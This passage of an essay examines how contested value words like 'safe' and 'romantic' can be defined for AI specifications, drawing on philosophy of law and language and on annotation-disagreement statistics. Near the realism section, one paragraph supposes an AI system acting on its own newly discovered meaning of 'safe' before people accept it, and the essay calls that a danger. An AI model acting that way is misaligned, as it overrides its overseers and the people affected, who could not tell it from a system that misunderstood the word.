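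Some philosophers reply that scientists will settle the difficult cases for words such as "gold", because we use such words for whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples we know. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on this, but they point out that we also classify things for other purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Scientists can find out how the doll affects a child's sleep or friendships, but safety has no underlying nature that would determine how much of those effects to accept.

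When a new case arrives, people can decide whether the word applies, let the word have two meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Any of these may work well for years. But an AI system that talks to millions of people will often encounter the new case before anyone has decided whether the word applies.

### The park rule

Lawyers have argued about borderline cases for decades using an imaginary rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, wrote that the rule plainly covers a car, but asked about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. He argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases that share some features with the standard ones but lack others. Logic can't decide these cases, because you can deduce whether the rule applies only after you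 have classified the object, so in Hart's words, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

Hart also described a bad way to decide what counts as a vehicle. A judge notices that a typical vehicle runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself, and then requires those three features in every case. The judge would have to ban an electric toy car and allow bicycles, whatever the effect on people in the park. OpineDB runs a similar risk when it replaces "romantic getaway" with "exceptional service or luxurious bathroom", since features that usually accompany a romantic getaway could become the test for one.

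In his reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) argued that even the core cases don't depend on the word alone. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it isn't obvious that the rule forbids it. Fuller thought that an ordinary car is an easy case only because we can see that the rule must exclude it, whether the aim is to keep the park quiet or to protect pedestrians.

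Fuller made the same point with a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man falls asleep upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another arrives with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the first man slept, but the second is much closer to what the law was meant to prevent. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) summarizes Fuller's position as the claim that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

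Stating a rule's purpose is therefore good practice for anyone who writes instructions for an AI system. It helps with the truck but less with a bicycle, which is acceptable if the purpose is quiet but may be too dangerous if the purpose is safety. If the people who wrote the rule wanted both, or never discussed which they wanted, a reader who looks for the purpose still has a choice to make.

Experiments suggest that definitions don't capture how people use even a plain word like "vehicle". *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, 2020) compared people's own judgments of what a word covers with the answers people reach from a dictionary definition or from data on how writers commonly use the word. An early version of the study included 999 members of the public, 230 law students and 98 American judges. The three methods gave systematically different answers, and legal training had little effect.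 Dictionary definitions tended to make a word cover too much, while data on common use pointed towards typical examples. For example, an airplane may fit a broad definition of "vehicle" because it carries people, but few writers mean an airplane when they write "vehicle".

A labelling guide is much longer than a dictionary entry, so its definitions might work better. But annotators who switch from their own sense of a word to a written definition may start giving different answers, and the definition's author may not have intended the change.

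People also differ in how much they care about a rule's purpose. Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues ran a survey experiment at 15 sites in different countries and cultures (*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*). People generally went by a rule's letter rather than its spirit when deciding which acts broke it, but the strength of this tendency varied markedly, because moral opinions influenced answers more in some places than others. Legal experts were better at setting their moral opinions aside. So two annotators could agree on what "vehicle" means and why the rule exists, and still disagree about whether a truck breaks it.

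### Can we separate the description from the evaluation?

The difficulties so far would arise for "vehicle" as much as for "safe", but value-laden words may have a further one. Philosophers call the concepts behind these words "thick" because they combine description with evaluation, unlike "thin" concepts such as good. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) gives the example of "open-minded". Calling someone open-minded describes how they tend to respond to evidence and also praises them for it.

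If a value-laden word could be split into a description and a feeling of approval, a developer could put the description in the specification and leave the approval to the user. "Romantic", for example, would then mean something like "private, softly lit and attentive", plus the approval.

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell argued against the view that a thick word's description can be separated from its evaluation. Bernard Williams, who made the term "thick" popular, took a similar view to McDowell's in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The argument is roughly that if the description were separable, an outsider could learn it alone and apply the word correctly to new cases without any idea of why people value what it picks out. But the things a thick word covers may have nothing in common that we could state without mentioning their value, in which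 case the outsider could not tell which new cases the word covers.

Many people would use the word "romantic" for a candlelit dinner, a sandwich that two people share in the rain, and a drive through the night to spend an hour with someone. An outsider who listed the physical features of these examples still wouldn't know whether a handwritten letter is romantic, or whether a candlelit dinner at which a couple negotiates a divorce is. Defining romantic acts as those that show another person how much they matter might also include a stalker's drive through the night, since he may be trying to show the same thing. Excluding him takes some understanding of what makes such attention welcome.

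Williams allowed that a perceptive outsider, such as a good anthropologist, could learn to anticipate how a community uses a value-laden word without adopting the community's outlook. But the outsider does have to understand, from the community's point of view, the value the word expresses.

Philosophers who want to keep the two parts separate have several replies. One is Blackburn's comparison of thick words with "funny". The things that make us laugh may have nothing else in common, and we may group them by our reaction rather than by perceiving a special property of funniness. On this view, the outsider fails because they lack the reaction or can't predict it.

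Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggested in 2009 that a definition can specify what kind of features matter without listing them. Following their pattern, an evening is romantic if it is good and has features of a certain general kind, perhaps related to intimacy, that make an evening good. This separates description from evaluation. It also explains why the outsider cannot tell where the word applies, since nobody can fill in the missing features without judging what makes an evening good. The account may well be right as philosophy, but as a specification it leaves the main question, which features those are, to the reader.

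Pekka Väyrynen goes further in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) and argues that the evaluation isn't part of the meaning of a word like "lewd". People who use the word usually convey the evaluation, but the situation can cancel it. Someone who thinks there is nothing wrong with sexually explicit shows won't want to call a show either "lewd" or "not lewd", because both seem to accept that explicitness is a fault. If disapproval were part of what "lewd" means, they could just deny that the show was lewd.

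"Romantic" fits this view fairly well, since someone can sensibly say "It's a very romantic hotel, and I can't stand it." If Väyrynen is right, a definition of "romantic" doesn't have to include approval, which removes one obstacle to defining it. But whoever writes the definition would still have to deal with blurred limits, several dimensions and new cases.

The argument from McDowell and Williams also seems weaker for "safe" than for "romantic". Lowrance splits safety into a risk, which we can measure, and a judgment that the risk is acceptable. An outsider with good statistics and a list of acceptable risk limits could predict quite well which toasters people call safe. They would do worse with chatbot replies, because people would first have to decide what counts as a harm.

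### More than a list of features

A common way to represent human values in a machine is to treat qualities such as helpfulness as features of an outcome, much as the number of bedrooms is a feature of a house, and to learn how much weight people give each one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this oversimplifies, because evaluative judgments don't reduce to features that anyone can observe directly.

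To judge whether a research paper is novel, you have to compare it with what the field already knows. To judge whether an action is helpful, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. To judge whether everyone could act in a certain way, you have to imagine what would happen if they did. Likewise, a dozen roses may be romantic from a partner who remembered an anniversary, while an identical dozen may be merely decorative from a hotel that puts them in every room.

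Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model human decisions in three stages. The first evaluates the options with a separate procedure for each concept, the second combines the results where it can, and the third chooses. The second stage may leave two options unranked. Their example is a choice between a democratic country where you risk poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. Some people can't say that either is better, or that the two are equally good, and a single overall score would hide this.

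Their argument is more hopeful than McDowell's. It shows that a checklist of surface features won't capture helpfulness, but a sufficiently rich procedure might. They also suggest that language models may already approximate the meaning of many evaluative words, having learned from so much human text how people use them.

That possibility is awkward for McDowell. If a model can apply "romantic" to new evenings as well as most people do, either it has grasped the point of the word or there was a descriptive pattern to learn after all, though perhaps one too complicated for anybody to state. In either case, the developer would still lack an exact definition. And even a model that follows common usage perfectly would have to choose between uses where people use the word differently.

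### Are "safe" and "romantic" essentially contested?

In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie coined the term "essentially contested concepts" for concepts whose meaning people never stop arguing about. His examples included art, democracy and social justice. He thought that these disputes were genuine and that every side could have good arguments, but that no argument would end them. He set out seven conditions for such concepts, and "safe" and "romantic" meet some of them better than others.

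| Gallie's condition | "Safe" | "Romantic" |
|---|---|---|
| The word credits something with a valued achievement | Partly, since it often praises only the absence of harm | Usually |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes | Yes |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes |
| Changing circumstances can alter its use unpredictably | Yes | Yes |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and defends its own | In AI policy, but rarely about streets | Rarely |
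| All sides look back to a shared original example | Not obviously | Not obviously |
| Their competition plausibly helps to develop what was good in it | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The third condition describes Ana and Ben exactly, but they aren't rivals. Ben doesn't think Ana betrays the true idea of romance when she books a private room with bad lighting, and he may not even know that she uses the word differently.

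Gallie used the last two conditions to distinguish a real contest over a word's meaning from mere confusion. He thought that people who disagree about democracy look back to the same long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, so they have something in common to argue over. People without a shared example may just be using one word for several things. An annotator who objects to a chatbot's rude joke and a scientist who worries about biological weapons may both say that a model isn't "safe". Using two separate words would probably help them more than arguing for longer.

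Critics of Gallie's idea worry that calling a concept "essentially contested" can make confusion look respectable and give people an excuse to stop clarifying what they mean. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron complained that lawyers had come to use the phrase for anything "very hotly contested", although Gallie meant that the dispute belongs to the core of the concept. The political theorist Barry Clarke recommended looking for the source of a dispute before using the label, since people may be arguing about something else, such as money or status.

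Gallie thought that people who believe their own use of a word is the only reasonable one will keep trying to persuade their opponents. He feared that once they learn nobody can win the argument, some might make "a ruthless decision to cut the cackle" and use force instead.

### Replacing the word

One solution is to replace an inexact concept with a more exact one. Rudolf Carnap called this "explication" in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The new concept should be similar to the old one in most cases, exact, fruitful and, if possible, simple. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which once included whales, with a narrower one that let them say much more that was true of all fish. Physicists likewise replaced "warm" with temperature.

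For an AI agent, "safe" could be defined as "fewer than one robbery per 50,000 walks after dark". This definition is exact and simple, matches most people's judgments in the clearest cases, and lets the agent choose a street without asking anyone what they value. It is also easier to criticize, because people can object to a number more easily than to a promise that the area is "safe".

Peter Strawson complained that explication, which replaces a vague concept with an exact one, changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who wishes they understood the human heart. The complaint seems unfair when "warm" is replaced by temperature, which serves nearly every purpose people had for "warm" and many others, but much fairer when "romantic" is defined in terms of service and bathrooms.

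Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe a real example of such a replacement. Researchers have long disagreed about what counts as intelligence, and some now propose to study a statistic called *g* instead. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is an estimate of the common factor behind their results, defined without reference to what anyone admires.

But values still enter the research. Somebody has to choose the tests, and there are still worries that *g* may vary from one set of tests to another. Researchers also study narrower abilities, such as working memory, and *g* doesn't determine where one of those ends and the next begins. When they defend a test as useful, they often point out that it predicts outcomes "that people deem important", such as success at school. The value judgment has moved from the definition to the choice of tests and outcomes, where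 fewer people will notice it.

A redefined word also tends to keep its old connotations. An agent that tells Ben a street is "safe" will sound as if it recommends walking there with his daughter, even if it means only that the street passed a test for robberies. A new label, such as "low robbery rate", would avoid this.

Another drawback of explication is that people can no longer use the word to criticize its definition. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives the example of a father who tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. The father has some cases in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he hasn't thought of, and he is ready to admit that something he considered fair was unfair if one of them can convince him. Dworkin said that such a father appeals to the concept of fairness, not to his own conception of it. If the father had defined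 "unfair" entirely by a list of forbidden acts, the children could have followed the instruction more reliably, but they couldn't have told him that the list was unfair.

The Cisco team needed the ordinary meaning of "harassment" for the same reason. Under the team's first definition, the labels were correct even when they missed requests for defamatory stories about politicians. The team could see the mistake only because it still had an idea of harassment that didn't come from the document.

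## Do people who apply a word differently really disagree?

When the Cisco team decided that its first definition of "harassment" was too narrow, it assumed that a definition of the word could be right or wrong. A sceptic could deny this and argue that people who apply a word differently may simply mean different things by it, which would explain why no single definition satisfies everyone.

British and American cooks would give opposite answers if asked whether biscuits go with gravy, because a British biscuit is something like a cookie and an American one is something like a scone. A recipe assistant only has to find out which kind of English the user speaks. The deflationary view needs no theory of contested concepts, because it treats "romantic" in the same way, except that the dialects are much smaller. Ana uses the word to mean something like "private, and preferably with some atmosphere",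 while Ben uses it to mean "full of atmosphere, and preferably private". On this view, when Ana says hotel X is romantic and Ben says it isn't, both are telling the truth.

If this view is right, developers can stop looking for the correct definition of a word and have the system learn each person's meaning, as a good travel agent does. The view also fits the PluriHarms study, where differences in harm ratings seemed largely individual. But it holds only if people have nothing left to disagree about once they understand one another.

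### Banning the word

The philosopher William James described a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what you mean by "go round". The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he never gets behind it. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers calls a dispute like this verbal, because it arises entirely from a disagreement about what an expression means.

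People often can't define the words they use, so it can be hard to tell whether they mean different things. Chalmers therefore proposes a test that doesn't need definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. Roughly, it is part of that dispute if reasonable people who settled the new question would also settle the old one. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was about more than the word. Otherwise it was verbal, with one exception discussed below.

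People who argue about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can give up the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. People arguing about whether Pluto is a planet will struggle to find anything they still disagree about without the word "planet". The test requires giving up close synonyms too, or the same argument will continue under another name. It can take several rounds, because the new sentence may contain another word that has to be given up.

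### Two guests and a hotel

Suppose Ana and Ben stop using the word "romantic". They already agree about how private and how atmospheric each hotel is. Ana says she would enjoy a weekend more at hotel X, Ben says he would rather stay at hotel Y, and each believes the other. If neither can think of anything else to dispute, they never disagreed about the hotels, and the deflationary view is right about their case.

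A small change to the case makes the dispute real again. If Ben adds that most couples would prefer Y, he is making a prediction that a survey could show to be wrong. If Ana and Ben are the couple, they have to agree on where to go on Saturday. They can describe that conflict without the word "romantic", and an agent that has learned perfectly what each of them means by it still has no reason to book one hotel over the other.

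### Two parents and a playground

Suppose a council asks parents about a playground's tall climbing frame. Carla says the playground is safe, and David says it isn't. When they explain what they mean without using the word "safe", they discover that Carla was comparing it with other playgrounds and David was comparing it with his living room, and that part of their dispute ends.

They also disagree about how often children get hurt. Carla thinks one child a year breaks an arm on the frame, and David thinks ten do. This is a dispute about facts, which the council's accident records could settle.

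Suppose the records show four broken arms a year. Carla says the council should keep the frame, because children learn to judge heights by climbing. David says four is too many and the council should put in a lower one. Part of their disagreement may again be about facts, such as whether climbing makes children more careful. But Carla and David could agree about every consequence of both frames and still disagree about which the council should choose. This is Lowrance's question of acceptable risk, and they could argue about it without using the word "safe".

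A deflationist might also ban "should", "acceptable", "too many" and "worth it". Carla and David would then have no way to state their disagreement, and by the test alone their dispute would look verbal. Chalmers calls this exception vocabulary exhaustion. He thinks some words, plausibly including the moral "ought", express concepts so basic that no simpler words could state the dispute. On his view, running out of words doesn't show that people have nothing to disagree about. He admits that he has no conclusive argument against people who deny that any concepts are this basic.

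The test therefore can't prove that disputes over values are real. But there is a simpler reason to think the playground dispute is real. The council will build only one frame, so Carla and David can't both get what they want, whatever either means by "should".

Chalmers notes that agreement can also be merely verbal, when people accept the same words but mean different things by them. Carla and David might both sign a petition for "a safe playground", though one wants softer ground under the climbing frame and the other wants the frame removed. If a company asks the public whether its AI should be "safe", many of the people who say yes will probably agree only in this sense.

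### Two communities and an answer about drugs

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the risks of MDMA. The chatbot describes the signs of an overdose, warns against mixing the drug with alcohol, and suggests having pills tested. Most people call the answer safe in a town with a big music festival, where volunteers test pills every summer, but most call it harmful in a town with a large addiction clinic.

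The towns can still disagree about facts without using either word. The clinic town expects such answers to encourage more people to try MDMA, while the festival town expects them to save lives. Both could be right. Even if everyone agreed that 50 more people would start taking MDMA for each death the answers prevented, the towns might still disagree about whether that trade-off is acceptable. Some people in the clinic town will also say that a company shouldn't help anyone take drugs, even if nobody gets hurt.

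They may also disagree about who decides. People in the festival town think that adults who will take the drug anyway are entitled to the information. Parents in the clinic town reply that nobody consulted them about a chatbot their teenagers also use. Giving each town its own definition of "safe" might help, but somebody would still have to decide which definition applies to a teenager from the clinic town who goes to the festival.

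The deflationary view explains very little of this. A system that had learned both towns' meanings could predict what each town would call the answer, but the company would still have to decide whether the chatbot should give that answer.

### When the word is worth arguing about

Chalmers's test moves an argument away from the word. But people sometimes have a good reason to keep arguing about the word itself, as Plunkett and Sundell explain in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013).

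In one of Plunkett and Sundell's examples, two cooks taste the same chili. Oscar says it's spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about what it tastes like but have different thresholds for "spicy", so each may be saying something true. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, so by using the word, Oscar is recommending a threshold, and Callie is resisting it. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people argue about how to use a word by using it, often without realising it.

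On their account, people disagree if they accept things that make incompatible demands. Oscar accepts that he and Callie should use "spicy" in a way that covers this chili, and Callie accepts that they shouldn't. What they literally say doesn't have to conflict, and even people who have never met can disagree in this way.

The stakes are much higher with "torture". The United Nations definition covers any act that inflicts severe suffering in order to punish someone or get information. In 2002 the US Justice Department required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. Someone who uses the narrower definition can say truly, in that sense of the word, that waterboarding isn't torture. But the choice of definition has consequences, because laws and public outrage attach to the word. Chalmers likewise uses "torture" as an example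 of a dispute that is in some sense verbal but still matters.

We can tell whether a word carries such consequences by asking how one person's use of it affects other people. In a hotel search, it usually doesn't affect them. If an agent uses Ana's meaning of "romantic" for Ana, Ben's results stay the same. But if a company's rule tells its assistant to refuse "unsafe" requests, whoever sets the threshold for "unsafe" decides what everyone can get from the assistant. People who would have set it somewhere else may understand the company's definition perfectly and still have a reason to fight it.

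These consequences depend on how people use a word, so "safe" doesn't always have them and "romantic" sometimes does. Ana can ask for a safe route home and accept more risk than Ben would, as long as she walks alone. People will care a great deal about what counts as "romantic" if a booking site awards a "romantic" badge that brings hotels more guests, or if Ben pays for a "romantic weekend" and then wants a refund.

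Some philosophers think that Plunkett and Sundell overstate the role of words in these disputes. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Carla and David could adopt the same definition of "safe" and still argue about the climbing frame. Two clerks could negotiate which states to file under "Midwest" only because they want to keep their files orderly.

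Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are about words. He objects that people who choose a word's meaning based on its existing social role get the justification backwards. A council that has to close every unsafe playground could save itself trouble by adopting a definition under which the frame is safe. David would answer that whether the playground is safe should determine whether the council closes it. Plunkett and Sundell could reply that preventing injuries is a good reason to choose a definition and avoiding trouble is a bad one. But once Carla and David are discussing injuries and what children gain from climbing, they have returned to the dispute they could state without the word "safe".

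### Whose standard makes it true?

Plunkett and Sundell's account is compatible with several theories of what people literally say when they call something tasty or romantic. Contextualists hold that the speaker's own standard is part of what the speaker says, so "the chili is tasty" means something like "the chili is tasty to me". This turns the deflationary view into a theory of meaning. It also explains why people confidently call food delicious without first checking whether others like it.

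But the view that "tasty" means "tasty to me" has trouble with ordinary conversations. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, imagines that John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary answers "No, I'm not a doctor!" Her "no" is strange, because she hasn't contradicted him. If "tasty" meant "tasty to me", it should be just as strange for her to answer "No, it's not tasty" when John says "It's tasty", but that sounds normal.

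A contextualist can reply that John and Mary are both talking about a standard for their whole group. Lasersohn doubts this too. If Mary says on a roller coaster that it isn't fun, John can answer "Oh, yes it is!" even though she belongs to the group and obviously isn't enjoying herself. If John meant only that most of the group enjoys it, he could prove his point with a survey, but a survey surely wouldn't convince her.

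MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, adds that people also disagree across conversations. At ten, he used to say that fish sticks are delicious. He now says that they aren't, and he believes he disagrees with his ten-year-old self, although the two can hardly settle on a shared standard.

Lasersohn and MacFarlane are relativists. They think that Ana asserts and Ben denies exactly the same claim, but that the claim is true or false only relative to a standard. MacFarlane argues that this isn't enough to explain disagreement, because if we judged each speaker by their own standard, both would still be right. He therefore makes accuracy depend on who is judging:

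An assertion is accurate, as a given person assesses it, if and only if the claim is true at ⟨w, s⟩,

where w is the world in which the speaker makes the assertion and s is the standard of the person assessing it.

| Standard we judge by | Ana: "X is romantic" | Ben: "X isn't romantic" |
|---|---|---|
| Each speaker's own | Accurate | Accurate |
| Ana's | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| Ben's | Inaccurate | Accurate |

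MacFarlane's rule excludes the top row. Nobody who applies a single standard can call both assertions accurate, so Ana and Ben disagree, even though neither is wrong by their own standard.

MacFarlane suggests that arguments nobody can win are useful because people find them uncomfortable and so try to bring their tastes closer together. We want others to laugh at our jokes, for example, and to tell jokes that we find funny. If he is right, an AI system that quietly applies words the way each user does will remove some discomfort that does people good. But Plunkett and Sundell's account can explain the disagreement without making truth relative to anybody, and their *Metalinguistic Negotiation* argues that this seriously undermines the main arguments for relativism.

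For a hotel search, it hardly matters which of these theories is right, because under all of them the agent should learn Ana's standard and use it when she is looking for a room. The choice matters more if a chatbot simply tells Ben that hotel X is romantic. A contextualist has to work out whose standard that sentence is about, which is difficult because the chatbot has no experience of staying in hotels. A relativist can say that the sentence is inaccurate by Ben's standard, regardless of who or what produced it. The chatbot could avoid the problem by telling Ben that the hotel is private but has little atmosphere.

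### Could everyone be wrong?

Realists think that a word can have a correct application which everybody might be missing. This is hard to believe about "tasty". MacFarlane points out that if foods were objectively delicious or not, most of us would have to be taste-blind, much as some people are colour-blind. Colour-blind people learn to be cautious about calling things red or green, but few people become cautious about their favourite food on learning that others hate it. (Davies replies that in at least one setting people don't follow the usual rule for calling food "not tasty", and that realism remains possible there. This seems a narrow exception.)

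"Romantic" may be less personal than "tasty". *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)*, a paper on detecting AI-written peer reviews (Freijedo Aduna, Yaiche and colleagues, 2026), draws on linguists' distinction between words of personal taste and aesthetic words such as "elegant". People can judge elegance by shared standards as well as by their own preferences. Most people would expect somebody who calls a bus depot romantic to explain why, but would put enjoying liver down to unusual tastes.

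People are much more willing to think they might be wrong about "cruel". Many teachers who used to cane their pupils knew exactly what caning involved and didn't think it was cruel. Those who later changed their minds would probably say they had been wrong, not that they used to speak a different dialect. A relativist can explain this, since the old judgment is inaccurate by the teachers' present standards. But the relativist has to add that the new judgment is just as inaccurate by the old standards, while the teachers think they have learned something.

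In Dworkin's terms, they may have kept the concept of cruelty but found a better conception of it, as the father in his example was ready to do with fairness. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin applied the distinction to the US Constitution, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". The people who adopted that clause didn't think it ruled out the death penalty. If they put their own conception of cruelty into law, that settled the question for later courts, but if they put the concept into law, a later court can ask whether the death penalty is in fact cruel and may decide that it is.

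Dworkin later argued, in a passage about political values that Knight quotes, that to show one conception is better than another, you have to show how it fits with appealing conceptions of other values. David would have to connect his idea of a safe playground with what adults owe to children, and Carla would have to connect hers with freedom and growing up. Either of them might change their mind in the process. But they might also end up with two different but coherent outlooks, and it isn't clear how to choose between those using Dworkin's method.

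It is tempting to argue that people who seriously disagree about cruelty must share a concept, since otherwise they would be talking past each other. Plunkett and Sundell's main point is that this doesn't follow, because people who mean different things can disagree about which meaning to use. A long and serious argument about a word is therefore weak evidence that the word has a correct application. (It isn't evidence against one either.)

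A realist who writes a specification has a reason to treat every definition as provisional. The document should keep the ordinary word next to the definition, and people should have some way to object that the definition gets the word wrong. Someone who thinks there is only negotiation could want the same arrangement but would judge the results differently. On that view, everyone the rule affects has a claim to be heard, and a frame halfway between Carla's height and David's may be a perfectly good outcome. The realist treats the dispute as an inquiry, in which one person with a good argument can be right against everyone else and the halfway frame may be a mistake.

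Realism also brings a danger that the other views mostly avoid. If there is a correct meaning of "safe" that everyone has missed, an AI system might find it and act on it. The people affected could not tell that system from one that had misunderstood the word. Even a convinced realist should therefore want the system to argue for the new meaning and act on it only once people accept it.

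## What can no single specification do when people disagree?

A company that writes a rule about "safe" requests has to decide each case without waiting for philosophers to settle whether the word has a correct meaning. When people disagree about a case, some of them will think the company's answer is wrong. No definition can reduce their number below the number who reject the most popular answer, which is larger when people are more evenly split.

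### The agreement ceiling

Suppose 70% of people call a street safe and 30% call it unsafe. A specification that gives the street a single label can match at most 70% of them, by labeling it "safe". In general, if a share p of people call something safe and the rest call it unsafe, a single label can match at most max(p, 1 − p) of them. The average of this maximum over all the items is the agreement ceiling, the largest share of people's judgments that one fixed set of answers can match.

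| | Share who call it safe | Best single label | Share it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping street | 0.95 | Safe | 0.95 |
| Side street | 0.70 | Safe | 0.70 |
| Underpass | 0.55 | Safe | 0.55 |

The ceiling for these three places is (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.55)/3, or about 0.73. Even a model with perfect information about everyone's judgments would contradict about 27% of them, because it can give each place only one label. Varying the label at random wouldn't raise the ceiling. If the model labels a place "safe" with probability q, it matches qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) of people on average, which is never more than the larger of p and 1 − p.

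A written definition will usually do worse than the ceiling, which allows a separate decision about each place. A definition has to produce all the labels from the same rules, and those rules may not always give the majority's answer.

A ceiling, like a reliability score, depends on who is judging and what they are judging. In the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, the ceiling was 52%, because a single label could match at most 25 of the 48 Black and White annotators. For a question about the weather, it would be close to 100%.

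The ceiling also doesn't show who loses. If people split 70 to 30 on each of ten streets, the ceiling is 0.70 whether the same 30% of people lose every time or everyone loses three times in ten. People would probably accept the second arrangement much more readily.

### Allowing for careless labels

Labeling mistakes make the largest share of people that one answer can satisfy look smaller than it is. Suppose everyone agrees that a street is safe, but each person enters the wrong label 10% of the time. Only 90% of the labels will be "safe", although a single answer could satisfy everybody. If people really split 70 to 30 and make mistakes at the same rate, the labels will split 66 to 34, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

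Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, worked out how to reverse this. They wanted to compare a classifier with each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item again and again. With two possible labels, the true share is

p* = (p − f)/(1 − 2f),

where p is the share in the data and f is the probability that a label differs from the annotator's primary one. With p = 0.66 and f = 0.1, this gives 0.56/0.8 = 0.70, as it should.

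Repeated labels reveal f, because people contradict themselves with probability r = 2f(1 − f).

The largest of their five datasets had 1.8 million online comments, which annotators had labelled as toxic or not, and about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, they contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f was about 0.18. By the formula, a 60–40 split on such a comment is really about 65–35.

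The researchers then scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's label. It would be perfect against majority labels, but they scored it against the labels of individual people, with and without the correction for slips.

| Task | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an article is credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Rating how adult a web page is | 79.1% | 79.5% |
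| Naming the object in a picture | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Choosing the right sense of a word | 98.7% | 99.7% |

For toxic comments they used a different score, ROC AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The imaginary classifier scored 0.70 without the correction and 0.73 with it. A real model they trained on the same comments scored 0.97 against majority labels but only 0.73 against individuals' labels. Researchers have since cited this kind of drop to argue against training on majority labels alone.

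So slips explained some of the disagreement about toxicity, but most of the shortfall remained. The figure for credibility is less certain. That dataset had only 50 articles and no repeated labels, so Gordon and colleagues estimated f from how predictable each annotator's labels were. On the toxic comments, this method gave a higher score than the repeated labels did (0.81 against 0.73), so the true ceiling for credibility may be below 62.6%.

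The correction also closed only about a quarter of the gap in accuracy between ordinary labels and primary ones when the researchers checked it on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times. Like any check based on repeated labels, it can't distinguish an annotator who consistently misreads the instructions from one who has an unusual view of toxicity.

### A majority that contradicts itself

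A company that accepts the ceiling and follows the majority may still end up with an inconsistent specification. Specifications usually contain criteria as well as verdicts, and the majority's view of the criteria may imply a different verdict from the one the majority supports.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla agree that an area is safe if and only if it has low crime and a low risk of accidents, but they disagree about whether one particular area is safe.

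| | Is crime low? | Is accident risk low? | Is the area safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each person is consistent, the majority judgments contradict each other. They are that the area meets each criterion, that any area meeting both is safe, and that this area is not safe. An agent that takes a vote on each criterion and then applies the agreed definition will send people to an area that two of the three consider unsafe.

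The problem can get worse with more criteria. In DICES, a reply counted as unsafe if an annotator answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm. If three annotators each object to a reply for a different reason, all three call it unsafe, but no question gets more than one "yes". A company that settled each question by majority and then applied the rule would label the reply safe, even though every annotator called it unsafe.

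List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. They considered any method that turns people's judgments on a set of connected statements into one set of judgments for the group. The statements include at least two independent ones, such as "crime is low" and "accident risk is low", together with "both are true" and its denial. No method can meet all of these conditions:

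- It works for every combination of views that people could hold, as long as each person's own views are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- It treats people equally, so that swapping two people's views changes nothing.
- It treats statements equally, so that the group's view of a statement depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every statement.
- The group's views are also complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

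A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It could let one person decide, at least when the votes conflict. It could also give some statements priority, for example by voting only on the criteria and accepting whatever follows. A company does this when it applies a written definition, but the result may contradict what most people think of the case in front of them. The group must also agree on which statements come first. Ben might say that he is surer of his view of the area than of his view of its crime figures, and that if the area counts as safe under the definition, the definition must be wrong.

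A group can also avoid conflicting views by leaving some questions undecided. List and Pettit report that a group's views will never conflict if it accepts a statement only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do, where k is the number of statements. With three statements, Ana, Ben and Carla need a majority of more than two thirds, so all three must agree. They aren't unanimous about any of the statements, so they reach no verdict. For the 16 questions and the overall label in DICES, k is 17, and at least 98 of the 104 annotators would have to agree.

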